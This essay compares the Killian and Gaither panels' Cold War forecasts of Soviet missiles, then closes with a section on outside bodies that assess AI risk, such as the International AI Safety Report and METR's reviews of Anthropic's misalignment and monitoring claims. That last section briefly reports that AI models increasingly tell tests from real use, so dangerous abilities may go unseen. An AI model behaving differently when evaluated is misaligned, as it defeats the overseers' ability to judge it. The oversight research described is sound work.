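By February 1960 the agencies were estimating what the Soviet Union would actually build. The U.S. Intelligence Board's *Soviet Capabilities for Strategic Attack Through Mid-1964* (1960) forecast 35 missiles on launchers by the middle of that year and 140 to 200 a year later. The agencies saw no sign of a crash programme. By August they could not agree on a single forecast, and the State Department's *Soviet Capabilities for Long Range Attack Through Mid-1965* describes the three possible Soviet programmes they set out instead. For mid-1961 the Army and Navy expected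 50 missiles, the CIA 150 and the Air Force 200, according to CIA briefing notes from May 1961. By then the CIA had lowered its estimate to between 50 and 100.

The table compares these forecasts with later evidence.

| Forecast for | Made in | Soviet ICBMs forecast | Later evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1959 | November 1957 (Gaither panel) | A "significant" force, with no number | One launch pad at the test range in July 1959, with two more under construction |
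| Mid-1959 to mid-1960 | December 1957 | 100 | No launch site identified outside the test range |
| Mid-1961 | February 1960 | 140–200 | Four launchers at one complex, besides the test range |
| Mid-1961 | August 1960 | 50, 150 or 200 | The same |
| Mid-1961 | June 1961 | 50–100 | The same |
| September 1961 | September 1961 | 10–25 | The same |
| 1961 or 1962 | August 1958 | 500 | Still only 105–120 in October 1963 |
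| Mid-1963 | August 1960 | 200, 400 or 700 | 105–120 in October 1963 |
| Mid-1963 | September 1961 | 75–125 | 105–120 in October 1963 |

The figure of four launchers comes from an American estimate of late 1963, published by the State Department. It covers the first type of Soviet ICBM, which Americans called the SS-6. Its successor was not yet in service in mid-1961. The Soviet Union could also have fired a few missiles from the test range in an emergency. Even so, the lowest forecast for mid-1961 was roughly ten times too high, and the Air Force's forecast was about four times the lowest one.

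The agencies were much more accurate once they had found some launch sites. In September 1961 they forecast 75 to 125 launchers for mid-1963, but the Air Force dissented and predicted about 250. The State Department's *National Intelligence Estimate* from late 1963 gives 105 to 120 in operation on 1 October.

### Photographs of missile sites

The U-2 first photographed the Soviet ICBM test range on 5 August 1957. Planners did not know its exact location, so the pilot followed the railway lines east of the Aral Sea. Analysts took the range's name, Tyuratam, from a German wartime map. Better pictures from a second flight on 28 August showed a single launch pad. When a U-2 returned in July 1959, still only one pad was in use, as Pedlow and Welzenbach recount.

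The SS-6 was so large that analysts believed the Soviet Union could deploy it only near a railway. At Tyuratam the tracks ran up to the pad. Early in 1960 Allen Dulles therefore argued that U-2s could settle the question by flying along the railways, but a flight that February found no missile sites. The Air Force still insisted that the Soviet Union had deployed as many as 100 missiles, while the Army, the Navy and the CIA doubted that it had deployed any.

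Part of the disagreement was over how to interpret a lack of evidence. When the Soviet Union paused its ICBM tests, the CIA concluded, correctly, that the missile was having problems, while the Air Force concluded that it was ready. In August 1960 the Army's intelligence chief objected that the agencies were dismissing negative evidence as insufficient, which led to "unrealistic over-estimation". He was right, though the Army had its own reason to doubt a threat that might bring the Air Force more money. U-2s had covered so little of the Soviet Union that the Air Force could always suppose the missiles were somewhere else, and Khrushchev's boasts about mass production made this easier to believe.

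Francis Gary Powers's last flight was meant to help settle the matter. Its planned route covered railways in the north, where analysts had suspected an SS-6 site since late 1959. A photograph of one finished site would have shown them what to look for elsewhere. After he was shot down, the search had to wait for the Corona satellites.

The new estimate of September 1961 appears in the State Department's *Strength and Deployment of Soviet Long Range Ballistic Missile Forces* (1961). Censors have blacked out the name of its main new source, but the agencies wrote that their coverage had improved greatly "since mid-1960", which is consistent with the source being Corona. Gresham, in a popular history, adds that some of the information came from Oleg Penkovsky, a Soviet officer who spied for the West.

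The analysts had learned that launch sites in the field closely resembled those at the test ranges. They now had five confirmed or possible ICBM complexes, two of them in places they had never suspected. Many suspected sites turned out to be empty. They believed they had good coverage of more than half of the areas where ICBMs were most likely to be. A photograph showing no launch site was now much stronger evidence that none was there than it had been in 1960, and within four months the estimate of current strength fell from 50–100 to 10–25.

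### Why there were so few SS-6s

The agencies thought the SS-6 was powerful and reliable but "probably too cumbersome" for large-scale deployment. Soviet engineers had designed it early in their work on missiles and nuclear weapons. The agencies believed that Soviet leaders decided in about 1958 to deploy only a few and push ahead with a smaller missile. The Soviet Union may have started building one or more additional SS-6 sites and then cancelled them. The smaller missile was not ready until 1962, so the Soviet ICBM force hardly grew for several years.

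This was an American inference about a Soviet decision, but later events support it. By the end of 1961 the Soviet Union had begun building all 18 of the ICBM complexes that US intelligence agencies had found by late 1963. Technical problems with the new missiles interrupted this programme too.

The Soviet Union had many more missiles of shorter range. In September 1961 the agencies estimated that it had 250 to 300 launchers for missiles with ranges of 700 and 1,100 nautical miles. Most were in the western Soviet Union and could reach NATO countries from Norway to Turkey. In early 1960 the agencies had forecast 250 such launchers for mid-1961, so they were roughly right about these missiles but badly wrong about ICBMs. One likely reason is that they had much more evidence about the shorter-range missiles, because the Soviet Union had test-fired the 700-mile missile about twice a month from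 1955.

The Gaither panel guessed that the Soviet Union was shifting its effort from bombers to long-range missiles. Missiles were becoming more important, but most of those the Soviets deployed over the next four years could not reach the United States.

### McMillan's analysis for Eisenhower

Brockway McMillan, a consultant to Killian, gave Eisenhower an estimate of how many ICBMs the Soviet Union would have needed to disarm SAC. The estimate came from a study that had grown out of work on missile defence. McMillan's paper and Killian's introduction are both dated 4 March 1959. The State Department's list of documents gives the same date for the presentation, though the president's staff secretary did not write up the meeting until 17 March.

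*Presentation by McMillan to Eisenhower* assumed that 60 percent of Soviet missiles would work and that half of those would land within 3⅓ miles of their target. McMillan assigned five missiles to each SAC base and 50 to 100 more to other installations, such as air-defence and communications centres, for a total of about 200 missiles for 1959. He thought that even half as many could deal a destructive blow.

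It is possible to check what five missiles per base would achieve. As an illustration, suppose that a missile destroys the parked bombers whenever it lands within the aiming error:

- One missile has a 0.6 chance of working and then a 0.5 chance of landing close enough, so it succeeds 30 percent of the time.
- Five missiles all fail with a probability of 0.7⁵, or about 17 percent.
- At least one of the five therefore succeeds about 83 percent of the time.

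McMillan's own figures were slightly worse for SAC. He thought a one-megaton explosion could destroy unsheltered aircraft from 3½ miles away. If misses follow a bell curve, one missile would then succeed about 32 percent of the time, and at least one of five would succeed about 86 percent of the time.

McMillan overstated the case when he described five missiles as enough "to be certain" of destroying a base's aircraft. In early 1958 SAC had 31 bases. With an 83 percent chance of success at each, an attacker would on average leave about five undamaged, and would destroy all 31 only about once in 300 attempts. If each base had 15 bombers ready, as in the example Eisenhower had discussed with Twining, more than 70 bombers would survive even with no warning. A Soviet planner would have needed more missiles or a second attack by bombers, which McMillan thought the Soviet Union would probably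 want to make anyway.

Shelters made a much bigger difference. If they could withstand 100 pounds per square inch, a one-megaton warhead would have to land within three-quarters of a mile to destroy them. McMillan calculated that this would take almost 200 missiles per target instead of five. His comparison overstates the benefit of shelters a little, because the 200 missiles would succeed about 98 percent of the time, compared with 86 percent for the five. For an equal chance of success, the attacker would need about 92 missiles, or 18 times as many as for an unprotected base.

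The number of bombers that would escape was much less certain. In McMillan's main case, the Soviet missiles arrived over an hour, which gave crews at many bases time to take off. He then considered a perfectly coordinated attack, with 100 to 300 missiles landing in the first five minutes. On the higher intelligence estimate, about 130 bombers would escape in mid-1960 and almost none in mid-1961. The country would lose about 40 aircraft for every minute of hesitation. He concluded that its true strategic position was "unclear", and that shelters, better warning and extra runways could reduce the uncertainty without new weapons.

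According to the record in *Foreign Relations of the United States*, Eisenhower pointed out that his advisers were predicting five years of Soviet missile production, though the Soviet Union might be having the same trouble producing missiles as the United States. McMillan had shown a range of estimates, but Eisenhower said the analysis still assumed that "we know what they are going to decide to do". An admiral at the meeting added that the analysis depended heavily on the intelligence estimates.

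Eisenhower was right about both Soviet production and Soviet decisions. A few weeks earlier he had told Pentagon officials that the Soviet Union would not be able to build a first-strike ICBM force in the near future. McMillan estimated that the four SS-6 launchers of 1961 were too few for a reliable attack on even one SAC base. The agencies' upper figure of 25 would have been enough to attack five bases. The launchers could probably fire again, but only hours later, when the surviving bombers would have left. In September 1961 the agencies called the Soviet ICBM force a grave threat to a number of American cities but only a "limited threat" to US-based nuclear forces.

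### The congressional verdict of 1976

When the Joint Committee on Defense Production printed the Gaither Report in 1976, its foreword blamed the missile gap on "unduly alarmist views of Soviet capabilities". The foreword compared the panel's methods with the "simplified linear projections" that officials were then using to argue for more weapons. It also reported that the Kennedy administration had admitted that the Soviet Union probably had "fewer than a dozen" operational ICBMs at the time of the Gaither Report.

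That last figure, "fewer than a dozen", is literally correct but misleading, because the true number in November 1957 was almost certainly zero. A month after the Gaither Report, even the newly alarmed agencies did not expect the first ten missiles before mid-1958. The figure fits 1961 much better, so the committee may have attached a later finding to the wrong year.

The panel used the phrase "spectacular progress" to describe what Soviet industry had already achieved since 1946, much of which was real. The foreword is also wrong to present the phrase as a prediction about the Soviet Union.

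The charge of straight-line projection is only partly fair. The Soviets had no deployed ICBMs in 1957, so there was no trend to extend. The agencies worked out how fast Soviet industry could build missiles and assumed that Moscow would want them as soon as possible. Many people then read that upper limit as a forecast. The criticism applies better to the panel's projection of military spending, which held American spending constant, whereas Kennedy, according to the foreword itself, obtained more money for strategic weapons.

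The panel's forecast that Soviet output would be more than half of America's by 1980 is harder to judge. It matches the CIA's estimates from the 1970s and 1980s, which put the Soviet economy at somewhat more than half the size of the American one. Economists who re-examined the figures after the Soviet Union collapsed generally arrived at lower ones, some at about two-fifths or less. The panel's stated assumptions did not support its forecast, since they imply 39 percent, which is close to these lower estimates.

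The committee had a stronger case on defences, where the panel had been too hopeful about American engineering. Ten years after the panel called for a missile defence of cities, such a defence was still in research and development. A 1972 treaty limited missile defences, and the only American site was closing in 1976. By then the government had also cut its air defences to what the foreword calls "a shadow of former forces", because the threat had changed so much.

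### Whether the alarm was justified

The panel's findings about SAC were much more accurate than its forecast of Soviet missiles. The panel based those findings on SAC's own exercise results, not on intelligence about the Soviet Union. In 1959 McMillan still found that a few minutes could decide whether most of the force survived. SAC's overseas bases were also in danger. McMillan excluded nearly all American forces overseas from his count of what could strike back, because Soviet aircraft and missiles could already reach them.

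The Gaither panel was right that the Strategic Air Command lacked protection, but it was badly wrong about how soon the Soviet Union would have the ICBMs to attack it. The intelligence agencies made a similar mistake, which only partly excuses the panel. Its members knew how few solid facts they had, but they did not consider that the Soviet Union might choose to wait for a better missile.

The Gaither Report's warning might have helped prevent the danger it described. The panel's timetable was based on the assumption that American programmes would stay as they were, but some changed. If SAC's alert, the new radars and the hardened missile sites had convinced Soviet leaders that a surprise attack would fail, they might have decided that a large ICBM force was not worth building.

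The dates make it unlikely that American defences led the Soviet Union to deploy only a few SS-6s. It probably made that decision in about 1958, when SAC's alert was still small, Eisenhower's council had refused a crash programme for missile warning, and hardened missile sites were about three years away. Soviet planners could have anticipated some of this, since the intelligence agencies believed the Soviets could work out American programmes fairly accurately from open sources. But the planners would have had to give up on the SS-6 because of defences that Washington had barely begun to build.

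The agencies calculated in 1960 that the Soviet Union would need far more ICBMs for a disarming attack after 1961, as the United States hardened its missile sites. If Soviet leaders had wanted to exploit SAC's weakness, their best chance would have been to deploy a large force of SS-6s before that happened, even though the missile was awkward. They did not, and the agencies saw no sign that they were trying.

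The Soviet Union remained interested in missiles, working urgently on a second ICBM and building hundreds of launchers aimed at Europe and Asia. The SS-6's size and the delays to its successor explain this pattern much better than American precautions do. Those precautions may have influenced Soviet plans later in the 1960s, when Moscow had to decide how many of the newer missiles to build against hardened American sites.

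The precautions made SAC harder to destroy, which was worth doing even without a Soviet ICBM force, because the alert protected against the bombers the Soviets already had. The panel's case for 600 American ICBMs is harder to defend, because it rested largely on the prediction of an early Soviet ICBM force that never appeared.

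## Why the two panels' forecasts fared differently

The Killian panel's dates were not much more accurate than the Gaither panel's. In 1955 it warned that the United States might be in danger of defeat by surprise attack "as early as 1958", but no such danger had developed by then. The Killian panel has the better reputation, but people remember it mainly for proposing the U-2 rather than for its forecasts.

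What makes a panel's forecast accurate need not be what gets a government to act. A high price or a newspaper leak may change what a president does, but neither can make a forecast of Soviet missiles more accurate. The two panels differed in at least eight ways that might matter.

| | Killian panel | Gaither panel |
|---|---|---|
| Question | What technology could do about surprise attack | How well various defences would protect civilians, later widened to deterrence |
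| Size | About 42 members | More than ninety participants |
| Method | Judged current programmes and promoted some new ideas | Compared other people's studies |
| Best-known proposals | A spy plane to collect evidence about Soviet forces | Missiles and shelters to meet an assumed Soviet threat |
| Dates | Ranges, with the result depending on what Washington did | Ranges, assuming that American programmes stayed the same |
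| Cost | No total; about $35 million for the U-2 | About $44 billion |
| Route to the president | Private approval of the U-2 before the report | One private briefing, then the full council |
| Secrecy | Kept | Broken within about six weeks |

### Which differences mattered

The evidence best supports the explanation that the two panels proposed different things. An aircraft that photographs airfields is useful whether it finds a hundred bombers or none, but another 520 ICBMs, bought to match a Soviet force, are worth much less if that force does not exist.

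Within each report, too, proposals tended to fare worse if they depended on estimates of Soviet forces. The Killian panel's air-defence programme relied on estimates of Soviet bombers that were far too high, and it aged badly. The Gaither panel's case for keeping bombers on alert held up well, as it did not depend on a particular number of Soviet missiles. One exception is the Killian panel's boron fuels, which failed because they damaged engines, a problem that better intelligence about the Soviet Union would not have solved.

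The forecasts probably also fared differently because the panels had to answer different questions. Engineers can judge whether a missile will work, but they have no special skill in guessing how many a foreign government will buy. Killian's groups spent most of their time on engineering, while the Gaither panel's warning about 1959 depended on what the Soviet government decided. The Killian panel had to make the same kind of guess in its timetable, and it did not do especially well there either.

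It is harder to argue that the Killian panel's forecasts fared better because it invented while the Gaither panel synthesized. The Killian panel did not design the U-2 or start the ICBM programme. It chose well among other people's ideas, as the Gaither panel did when it took up RAND's argument about SAC. A panel that reviews existing studies risks repeating an error they share, but the Killian panel ran the same risk because it took its Soviet figures from the same intelligence agencies.

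The size of the panels and their audiences explains very little of the difference. Land's group of six was responsible for the U-2, and a steering committee of eleven ran the Gaither study, according to Robert Sprague in the American Archive of Public Broadcasting's *War and Peace in the Nuclear Age; Interview with Robert Sprague* (1986). Sprague kept the figures on SAC's takeoff times out of the main Gaither briefing because 60 or 70 people would hear them, but more than 50 had heard Killian's briefing in 1955 without a comparable leak.

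The dates in the Gaither Report made its mistake easy to see, though they did not cause it. The Killian panel had also given dates, and some of its members revised them within six months. On 4 November 1957, according to the State Department record, Eisenhower suggested keeping Gaither's group together to review the matter "every now and then". Instead, the follow-up went to the agencies and to Killian's new office, so the Gaither panel never issued a corrected timetable.

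Cost affected the government's response more than the quality of the forecasts did. The Gaither programme would have cost over 1,200 times as much as Eisenhower authorised for the U-2. The Killian panel also endorsed the ICBM programme, which cost billions and which Eisenhower funded, so comparing the Gaither programme with the U-2 alone is not quite fair. However, price was not the main reason the council turned down shelters.

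Eisenhower's trust in the panels is harder to judge, because the accounts conflict. Sprague remembered that at a private meeting after the council briefing, he spoke for 15 minutes about the danger to SAC, nobody said a word, and he sat with sweat running down his face until he got up and left. According to the National Security Council minutes, John Foster Dulles asked a question and the president thanked his visitors. Earlier that morning Eisenhower had said he could not thank the panel enough for its "marvelous piece of work". Some of this was politeness, but it does not suggest that he distrusted the panel.

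How each proposal reached Eisenhower seems to have mattered more than how much he liked the panel members. Killian and Land proposed a single aircraft, which he could approve in a conversation. Gaither's colleagues proposed a programme involving most of the government, and the National Security Council divided it among the agencies. Any panel with such a broad programme would probably have been treated the same way.

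The panel finished its text before the leak, so secrecy could not have affected the text's accuracy, though it may have affected what happened next. Recalling events 29 years later, Sprague said that William Foster, his co-director, and Paul Nitze organised the leak, starting with a dinner for sympathetic colleagues at Foster's home. He said he took no part and that the leak delayed some of the panel's measures. The political scientist Morton Halperin, in *The Gaither Committee and the Policy Process* (1961), concluded that leaks apparently came from inside the administration as well as from the panel, and that Gaither stayed out of the campaign.

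The delay Sprague described cannot have been very widespread, because the council ordered its follow-up studies in January, after the leak. The leak did spread confusion. Arthur Krock of the New York Times inferred from what he had heard that the panel wanted a first-strike strategy, then reported two days later that it did not. In March 1958 the Soviet premier, Nikolai Bulganin, was still complaining to Eisenhower about a "preventive war" idea in the secret report.

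### How far the contrast holds

Both panels feared a surprise attack on SAC and relied on official estimates, and at least six people worked on both. Membership and the source of the figures therefore probably do not explain why the two forecasts fared differently.

The two panels' long-range views were also more alike than their reputations. Both expected that by the mid-1960s a nuclear attack could ruin either country, and both were roughly right. The Gaither panel was also right that SAC needed a faster alert and that the United States needed better intelligence.

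The alert also gave the council something to measure. Sprague recalled that Robert Cutler began every council meeting on continental defence by announcing how many SAC bombers could take off within the warning time, and that the number passed 168 within nine months. Sprague is not entirely reliable on this subject. He said in the same interview that a third of SAC's planes were in the air around the clock within a week of the briefing, but the alert had begun before the briefing, with only 129 bombers. Still, if he was right about Cutler's routine, the panel had got the government to track a weakness it had previously only discussed.

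The two cases are also not independent. Photographs from the U-2 and the Corona satellites, both of which grew partly out of the Killian panel's work, helped show that the Gaither forecast was wrong. Sprague believed that the U-2 had even stopped the Soviet missile programme for about two years, because the Soviets knew that the Americans could see their launchers and waited until they could put them underground. If so, the first panel's success partly caused the second panel's failure. But the U-2 photographed only a small part of the Soviet Union, and the first launchers for the next Soviet ICBM were also above ground, so the size of the SS-6 remains a better explanation.

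The two panels differed in eight ways, and with only two cases to compare, almost any of those differences could explain why their forecasts fared differently. Sputnik is a ninth difference, because it was launched a month before the Gaither panel reported and nothing like it happened during the Killian study. Comparing proposals within each panel helps a little, though someone still has to choose which proposals to count.

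The contrast looks sharper in hindsight than it was. Land's group had underestimated Soviet radar, which tracked the first U-2 flights. If the Soviet Union had shot down one of those aircraft in July 1956, historians might now describe the group as overconfident scientists who provoked an international crisis for a few photographs, even though its proposal and reasoning would have been the same.

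People can also remember a forecast as better than it was. In 1986 Sprague said the Gaither timetable had predicted a military balance in 1972, and that this had proved very accurate. The timetable contains no such prediction, and the panel had feared that the 1970s would be extremely unstable.

### What historians have made of the panels

Halperin wrote while the Gaither Report was still secret, so he had to work from newspapers, speeches and congressional testimony. He compared it with NSC 68, Nitze's earlier call for rearmament. In his view, NSC 68 and the Gaither Report both ignored domestic politics and the president's budget limit. NSC 68 became the rationale for a military build-up because the Korean War broke out just after the National Security Council received it. The Gaither Report might have served the same purpose if Sputnik had persuaded Eisenhower to raise defence spending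 substantially.

Halperin was right that the Gaither panel did not treat the $38 billion ceiling as a limit on its recommendations. His comparison is a little unfair on the economics, since the panel did estimate its programme's effect on the budget, but it explains why a well-argued report could have so little immediate effect on spending.

He also gave a good reason for having outside panels. Serving military chiefs felt unable to admit serious weaknesses even while asking for more money, and he pointed out that Army chiefs spoke quite differently once they had retired. Sprague said more bluntly that no subordinate wants to tell the boss he is wrong. SAC's own exercise times had shown the danger to its bombers, but Sprague, an electronics manufacturer from outside the military, had to explain them to the president.

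Snead gives the Gaither panel a larger role, arguing that it provided the government with a blueprint for waging the Cold War and influenced John F. Kennedy's defence policy. Kennedy's programme resembled the panel's in some respects, with more missiles and stronger forces for small wars. But Halperin noted that a Rockefeller Brothers Fund study published in 1958 made very similar recommendations. Kennedy's advisers could have taken many of the same ideas from that study, so the resemblance does not prove that the panel influenced them.

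In *Eisenhower and the Missile Gap*, Roman describes Eisenhower as actively involved in all nuclear policy, and argues that the administration's private discussions anticipated much of the later public debate. The records of November 1957 fit this fairly well, since Eisenhower already had his own views on bombers and missiles when the panel briefed him. For a president this involved, a panel was one adviser among several, and he could make sensible decisions even if its forecast was wrong.

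Richard Damms, who wrote a history of Eisenhower's science advisers, sees the Killian panel as the start of their long influence in the White House. This suggests that the panel also earned its reputation because its leading members stayed close enough to the president to defend their projects.

The leak may also have changed how Eisenhower used outsiders. He had consulted civilian groups since 1953, when three teams argued for rival Cold War strategies in an exercise called Solarium. He valued such groups partly because they reported privately to him and he could use or ignore their advice as he chose. That arrangement broke down when some members of the Gaither panel began campaigning for its report, and Sprague feared that no president would appoint such a committee again.

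His fear was only partly justified. Eisenhower kept listening to outside scientists, including the panel whose work Killian and Brockway McMillan presented to him in 1959, but they now came through a committee inside the White House. That committee later had a similar problem. *Scientists and the Ethics of Cold War Weapons Research* (Bridger, 2011) recounts how a few of Richard Nixon's science advisers publicly opposed his plans for missile defence and a supersonic airliner, after which he dismantled the whole advisory system. Presidents seem to tolerate a wrong forecast more easily than a public argument. Later advisers had less independence and often just approved what the administration wanted.

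### Eisenhower's farewell warning

Eisenhower gave his farewell address on 17 January 1961, three days before Kennedy took office. It is famous for its warning about the "military-industrial complex". A few sentences later, he also warned that public policy could become "the captive of a scientific-technological elite". He worried that government contracts could replace curiosity in universities (Eisenhower, 1961), but added that people should respect scientific research.

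Eisenhower did not mention the Gaither panel in this remark, and the people he reportedly had in mind were not its leaders. Herbert York, the Pentagon's research director, later recalled asking him whom he had meant. Eisenhower named Edward Teller, the physicist who had campaigned for the hydrogen bomb, and Wernher von Braun, the rocket engineer. Both were skilled at promoting large programmes in public. The story rests on York's memory, but it fits Eisenhower's long irritation with people who sold weapons through the press.

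It also fits Eisenhower's experience with nuclear testing. For several years Lewis Strauss of the Atomic Energy Commission, Teller and the physicist Ernest Lawrence had told him that a test ban would endanger the country. He heard few scientists who disagreed until he brought the Science Advisory Committee into the White House, and its advice encouraged him to seek a ban. The men who answered his questions about limiting tests at Killian's briefing in March 1955 also had a stake in weapons work.

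Eisenhower had found that a president who hears only one group of experts cannot easily tell what they know from what they want, and he had dealt with this by finding other experts. The warning was therefore not a rejection of expert panels.

### Team B and the Rumsfeld Commission

Two later reviews of official threat estimates add slightly to the sample. The first began in the mid-1970s, when an intelligence advisory board urged the CIA to let outsiders test its estimates of Soviet strategic forces. Killian had led the board's predecessor, and Welzenbach traces the board back to the same period as the Killian panel. Among the critics of the estimates was Albert Wohlstetter, whose RAND study had reshaped the Gaither panel's assignment. He argued in 1974 that official forecasts made since the missile gap had usually been too low.

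In 1976 the CIA's director, George H. W. Bush, agreed to the experiment. The agencies' analysts were Team A, and the outsiders, who saw the same secret intelligence, were Team B. The historian Richard Pipes led the best-known group of outsiders, which studied Soviet aims and included Nitze. The group acknowledged in its report that the organisers had deliberately picked people known to take a darker view of the Soviet threat than the agencies did.

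Team B's main conclusion was that Moscow was seeking military superiority and preparing to fight and win a nuclear war. According to the online history *Team B*, the team described the Soviet Union as having "a large and expanding Gross National Product" and expected a very rapid military build-up. It thought the Soviet Union might have some 500 Backfire bombers by early 1984, but the actual number was less than half that. A later assessment quoted in the same history concluded that "virtually all of Team B's criticisms" of the official estimate had proved wrong.

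There was a case for choosing the members this way, because arguing strongly against an estimate is a good way to test it. But nobody appointed another team to argue that the official estimate was too high, so the exercise could only push it upward.

The Rumsfeld Commission of 1998 had a more balanced membership. Congress created it after US intelligence agencies judged in 1995 that no new country would, within 15 years, have a missile able to reach the 48 contiguous states, a judgment many Republicans thought too relaxed. Republican leaders, who controlled Congress, recommended six of the nine members and Democratic leaders three. Donald Rumsfeld chaired it, and the members included Richard Garwin, a physicist who had long criticised missile defence. They reached their conclusions unanimously.

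The commission warned that countries such as North Korea and Iran could have an ICBM within about five years of deciding to build one, perhaps with little warning. Six weeks later North Korea fired a three-stage rocket over Japan in a failed attempt to launch a satellite, which made the commission look prescient. But no such country had deployed an ICBM by 2003, and North Korea first successfully tested one in 2017, so the 1995 estimate's 15-year forecast was correct.

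The commission forecast what countries *could* do once they decided to, so these dates do not strictly refute it. But readers naturally took five years as a prediction, which made the forecast less useful as a guide to policy. Greg Thielmann, in the Arms Control Association's *The Missile Gap Myth and Its Progeny*, compares this with the missile gap, when people also mistook what Moscow could build for what it would build.

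### Whether such panels lean towards alarm

The Gaither panel, Team B and the Rumsfeld Commission all warned of dangers that did not appear on the schedule they suggested, and the Killian panel did the same in part of its timetable. Conflicts of interest may be one reason. Thielmann points out that the organisations with the best technical knowledge of a threat often benefit if the government takes it seriously, and that the government sometimes hires firms to assess foreign weapons when the same firms could win contracts to counter them. Several defence companies had employees on the Gaither panel. The adversary may also exaggerate its own strength. Nikita Khrushchev told his son that the number of Soviet missiles mattered less than whether Americans believed in Soviet power.

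Fear of blame probably matters as well, because overlooking a real attack is an obvious and terrible failure, while recommending an unnecessary radar station embarrasses hardly anyone. The Defense Science Board's *Capability Surprise* (2009), a report by the Pentagon's outside advisers, rightly observes that before a surprise, somebody has almost always given a warning that others ignored. But studying only surprises leaves out the warnings that came to nothing. The board recognised that the harder job is choosing which of many plausible warnings deserve money.

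The four panels are not a fair sample, however, because governments and legislatures tend to appoint outside reviews when somebody important is already worried, and people forget the reassuring ones. In 1996 a panel under Robert Gates, a former CIA director, examined the estimate that later led to the Rumsfeld Commission. It criticised the analysts' methods but found the case against an early ICBM threat even stronger than they had made it. Congress went ahead with the Rumsfeld Commission, and few people now remember the Gates panel.

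Official estimates have not been consistently better. The CIA's *Watching the Bear* describes an internal memorandum from August 1950, soon after the Korean War began, which suggested that Soviet leaders might feel justified in "assuming a substantial risk of war during the remainder of 1950". The agencies had been too slow to expect the Soviet atomic bomb, and they were later as wrong as the Gaither panel about ICBMs. In late 1957 the Air Force estimated that the Soviet Union would have 500 missiles in 1960. Thielmann says it had deployed two by the end of 1960.

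Having to keep producing estimates gave the agencies one clear advantage over a temporary panel. Between December 1957 and September 1961 they revised their forecast of Soviet ICBMs at least six times, and once they had good satellite photographs they got it nearly right. The Gaither panel did not revise its forecast after 7 November 1957.

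## Outside expert panels as a model for foresight about AI

Governments that want to foresee how artificial intelligence will develop face a problem similar to Eisenhower's. The technology changes quickly, many of the people who understand it best have a stake in it, and important facts are secret. But most of the secrets now belong to companies, such as OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, and Anthropic, which makes the competing system Claude.

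By late 2026 several outside bodies were assessing AI's future. Some summarised published research or polled experts. Others had begun sending a few people into AI companies to examine evidence the public could not see.

### Panels that work from published evidence

The International AI Safety Report grew out of a summit that the British government held in November 2023. The Canadian computer scientist Yoshua Bengio leads the roughly one hundred experts who write it. Its advisory panel has places for the 30 countries invited to the summit, the European Union, the United Nations and the OECD. The second full edition, published in February 2026, warned that AI models had become better at telling tests from real use, so developers might miss a dangerous ability before release. The Killian panel also complained of thin evidence, but it could propose a way to collect more, while the safety report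 mainly summarises other people's studies.

The UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI is newer and has a more formal mandate. According to the United Nations, the General Assembly created it in August 2025 and appointed its 40 members the following February, after more than 2,600 people applied. No country can have more than two members. Bengio co-chairs it with the Filipino journalist Maria Ressa, so the two international bodies share a leader, much as Eisenhower's panels shared at least six people. If the two international bodies agree, the overlap may be part of the reason.

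The panel must publish an annual assessment of AI's opportunities, risks and effects. The UN scheduled the first for a meeting in Geneva in July 2026. Members must disclose conflicts of interest, and UN officials have no power to review the findings. But the panel covers only non-military uses, does not prescribe policy and synthesises existing research. The UN calls it an "early-warning system", which is an ambitious description because the panel has no stated right to see AI companies' internal information.

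An Oxford white paper, *UN Independent Scientific Panel on AI Input* (2025), proposed pairing an expert committee with a council of 40 member states, to combine scientific rigour with political weight. The panel the UN created consists of 40 experts serving in a personal capacity. This makes it harder for governments to bargain over the findings, but also gives them less reason to feel bound by them.

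Neither body's main job is to put dates on events, but the Forecasting Research Institute, which collects predictions from experts and from people with strong forecasting records, does ask for dates. Suppose it asked when AI would outperform most professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation, and the median answer was 2050. That milestone would be much more precise than the Gaither panel's "significant" missile force, but nobody could score the answer for a long time. And because the milestone requires success in *every* such occupation, AI could transform most of them well before 2050 without proving the forecasters wrong.

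Forecasters can also choose a shorter horizon. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports a late-2025 Delphi study of 272 experts, a method in which people answer in rounds and can revise their views after seeing the group's. The experts rated 24 risks for probability and severity, and placed dangerous capabilities and competitive dynamics among the likely sources of the worst harms over the next five years. Comparing that ranking with events in 2030 would be a rough test, since people may still disagree about which harms AI caused.

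### Reviewers inside the companies

METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, tests advanced AI models and increasingly examines the companies that build them. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part in a pilot study for METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, which examined whether AI agents inside the companies might begin operating outside human control. In May, METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's February report on the risk that AI could automate AI research and judged that the report did not adequately support its conclusion. METR then prepared an updated review because it expected Anthropic to revise the report.

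Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), dated August, dealt at length with *misalignment*, in which an AI system pursues aims its developers did not intend. One of its numbered claims was that severe, pervasive misalignment the company had not noticed was "very unlikely". In October, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed this part of the report for METR in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Their best guess was that the risk of catastrophe had indeed been low in July, but mainly because the models were not capable enough to cause one. They gave less credit to Anthropic's training and safeguards, and called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment".

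The reviewers worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report. Examples that the company left out of the public version made them think its monitoring was weaker than outsiders would expect. Anthropic had the right to veto the review or redact any part of it, but made no redactions.

By then the terms were changing. In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had promised to give outside evaluators lasting, employee-like access. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), published on 15 October, announced that the company had started with a team from METR. Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (2026) reported that the team had six members and that Anthropic could not veto its findings. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) noted that the company can still require redactions of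 some sensitive material.

Redactions can remove much of the evidence behind an outside assessment. On 5 November METR published its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which examined how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research and drew on extensive private data from the company. METR reported that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, explaining that the material could help other developers move faster. METR was free to publish its main conclusions about risk, and it listed the important evidence it could and could not discuss. In a companion document, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the models of mid-July was low, but thought those models might already have crossed Anthropic's own early warning threshold.

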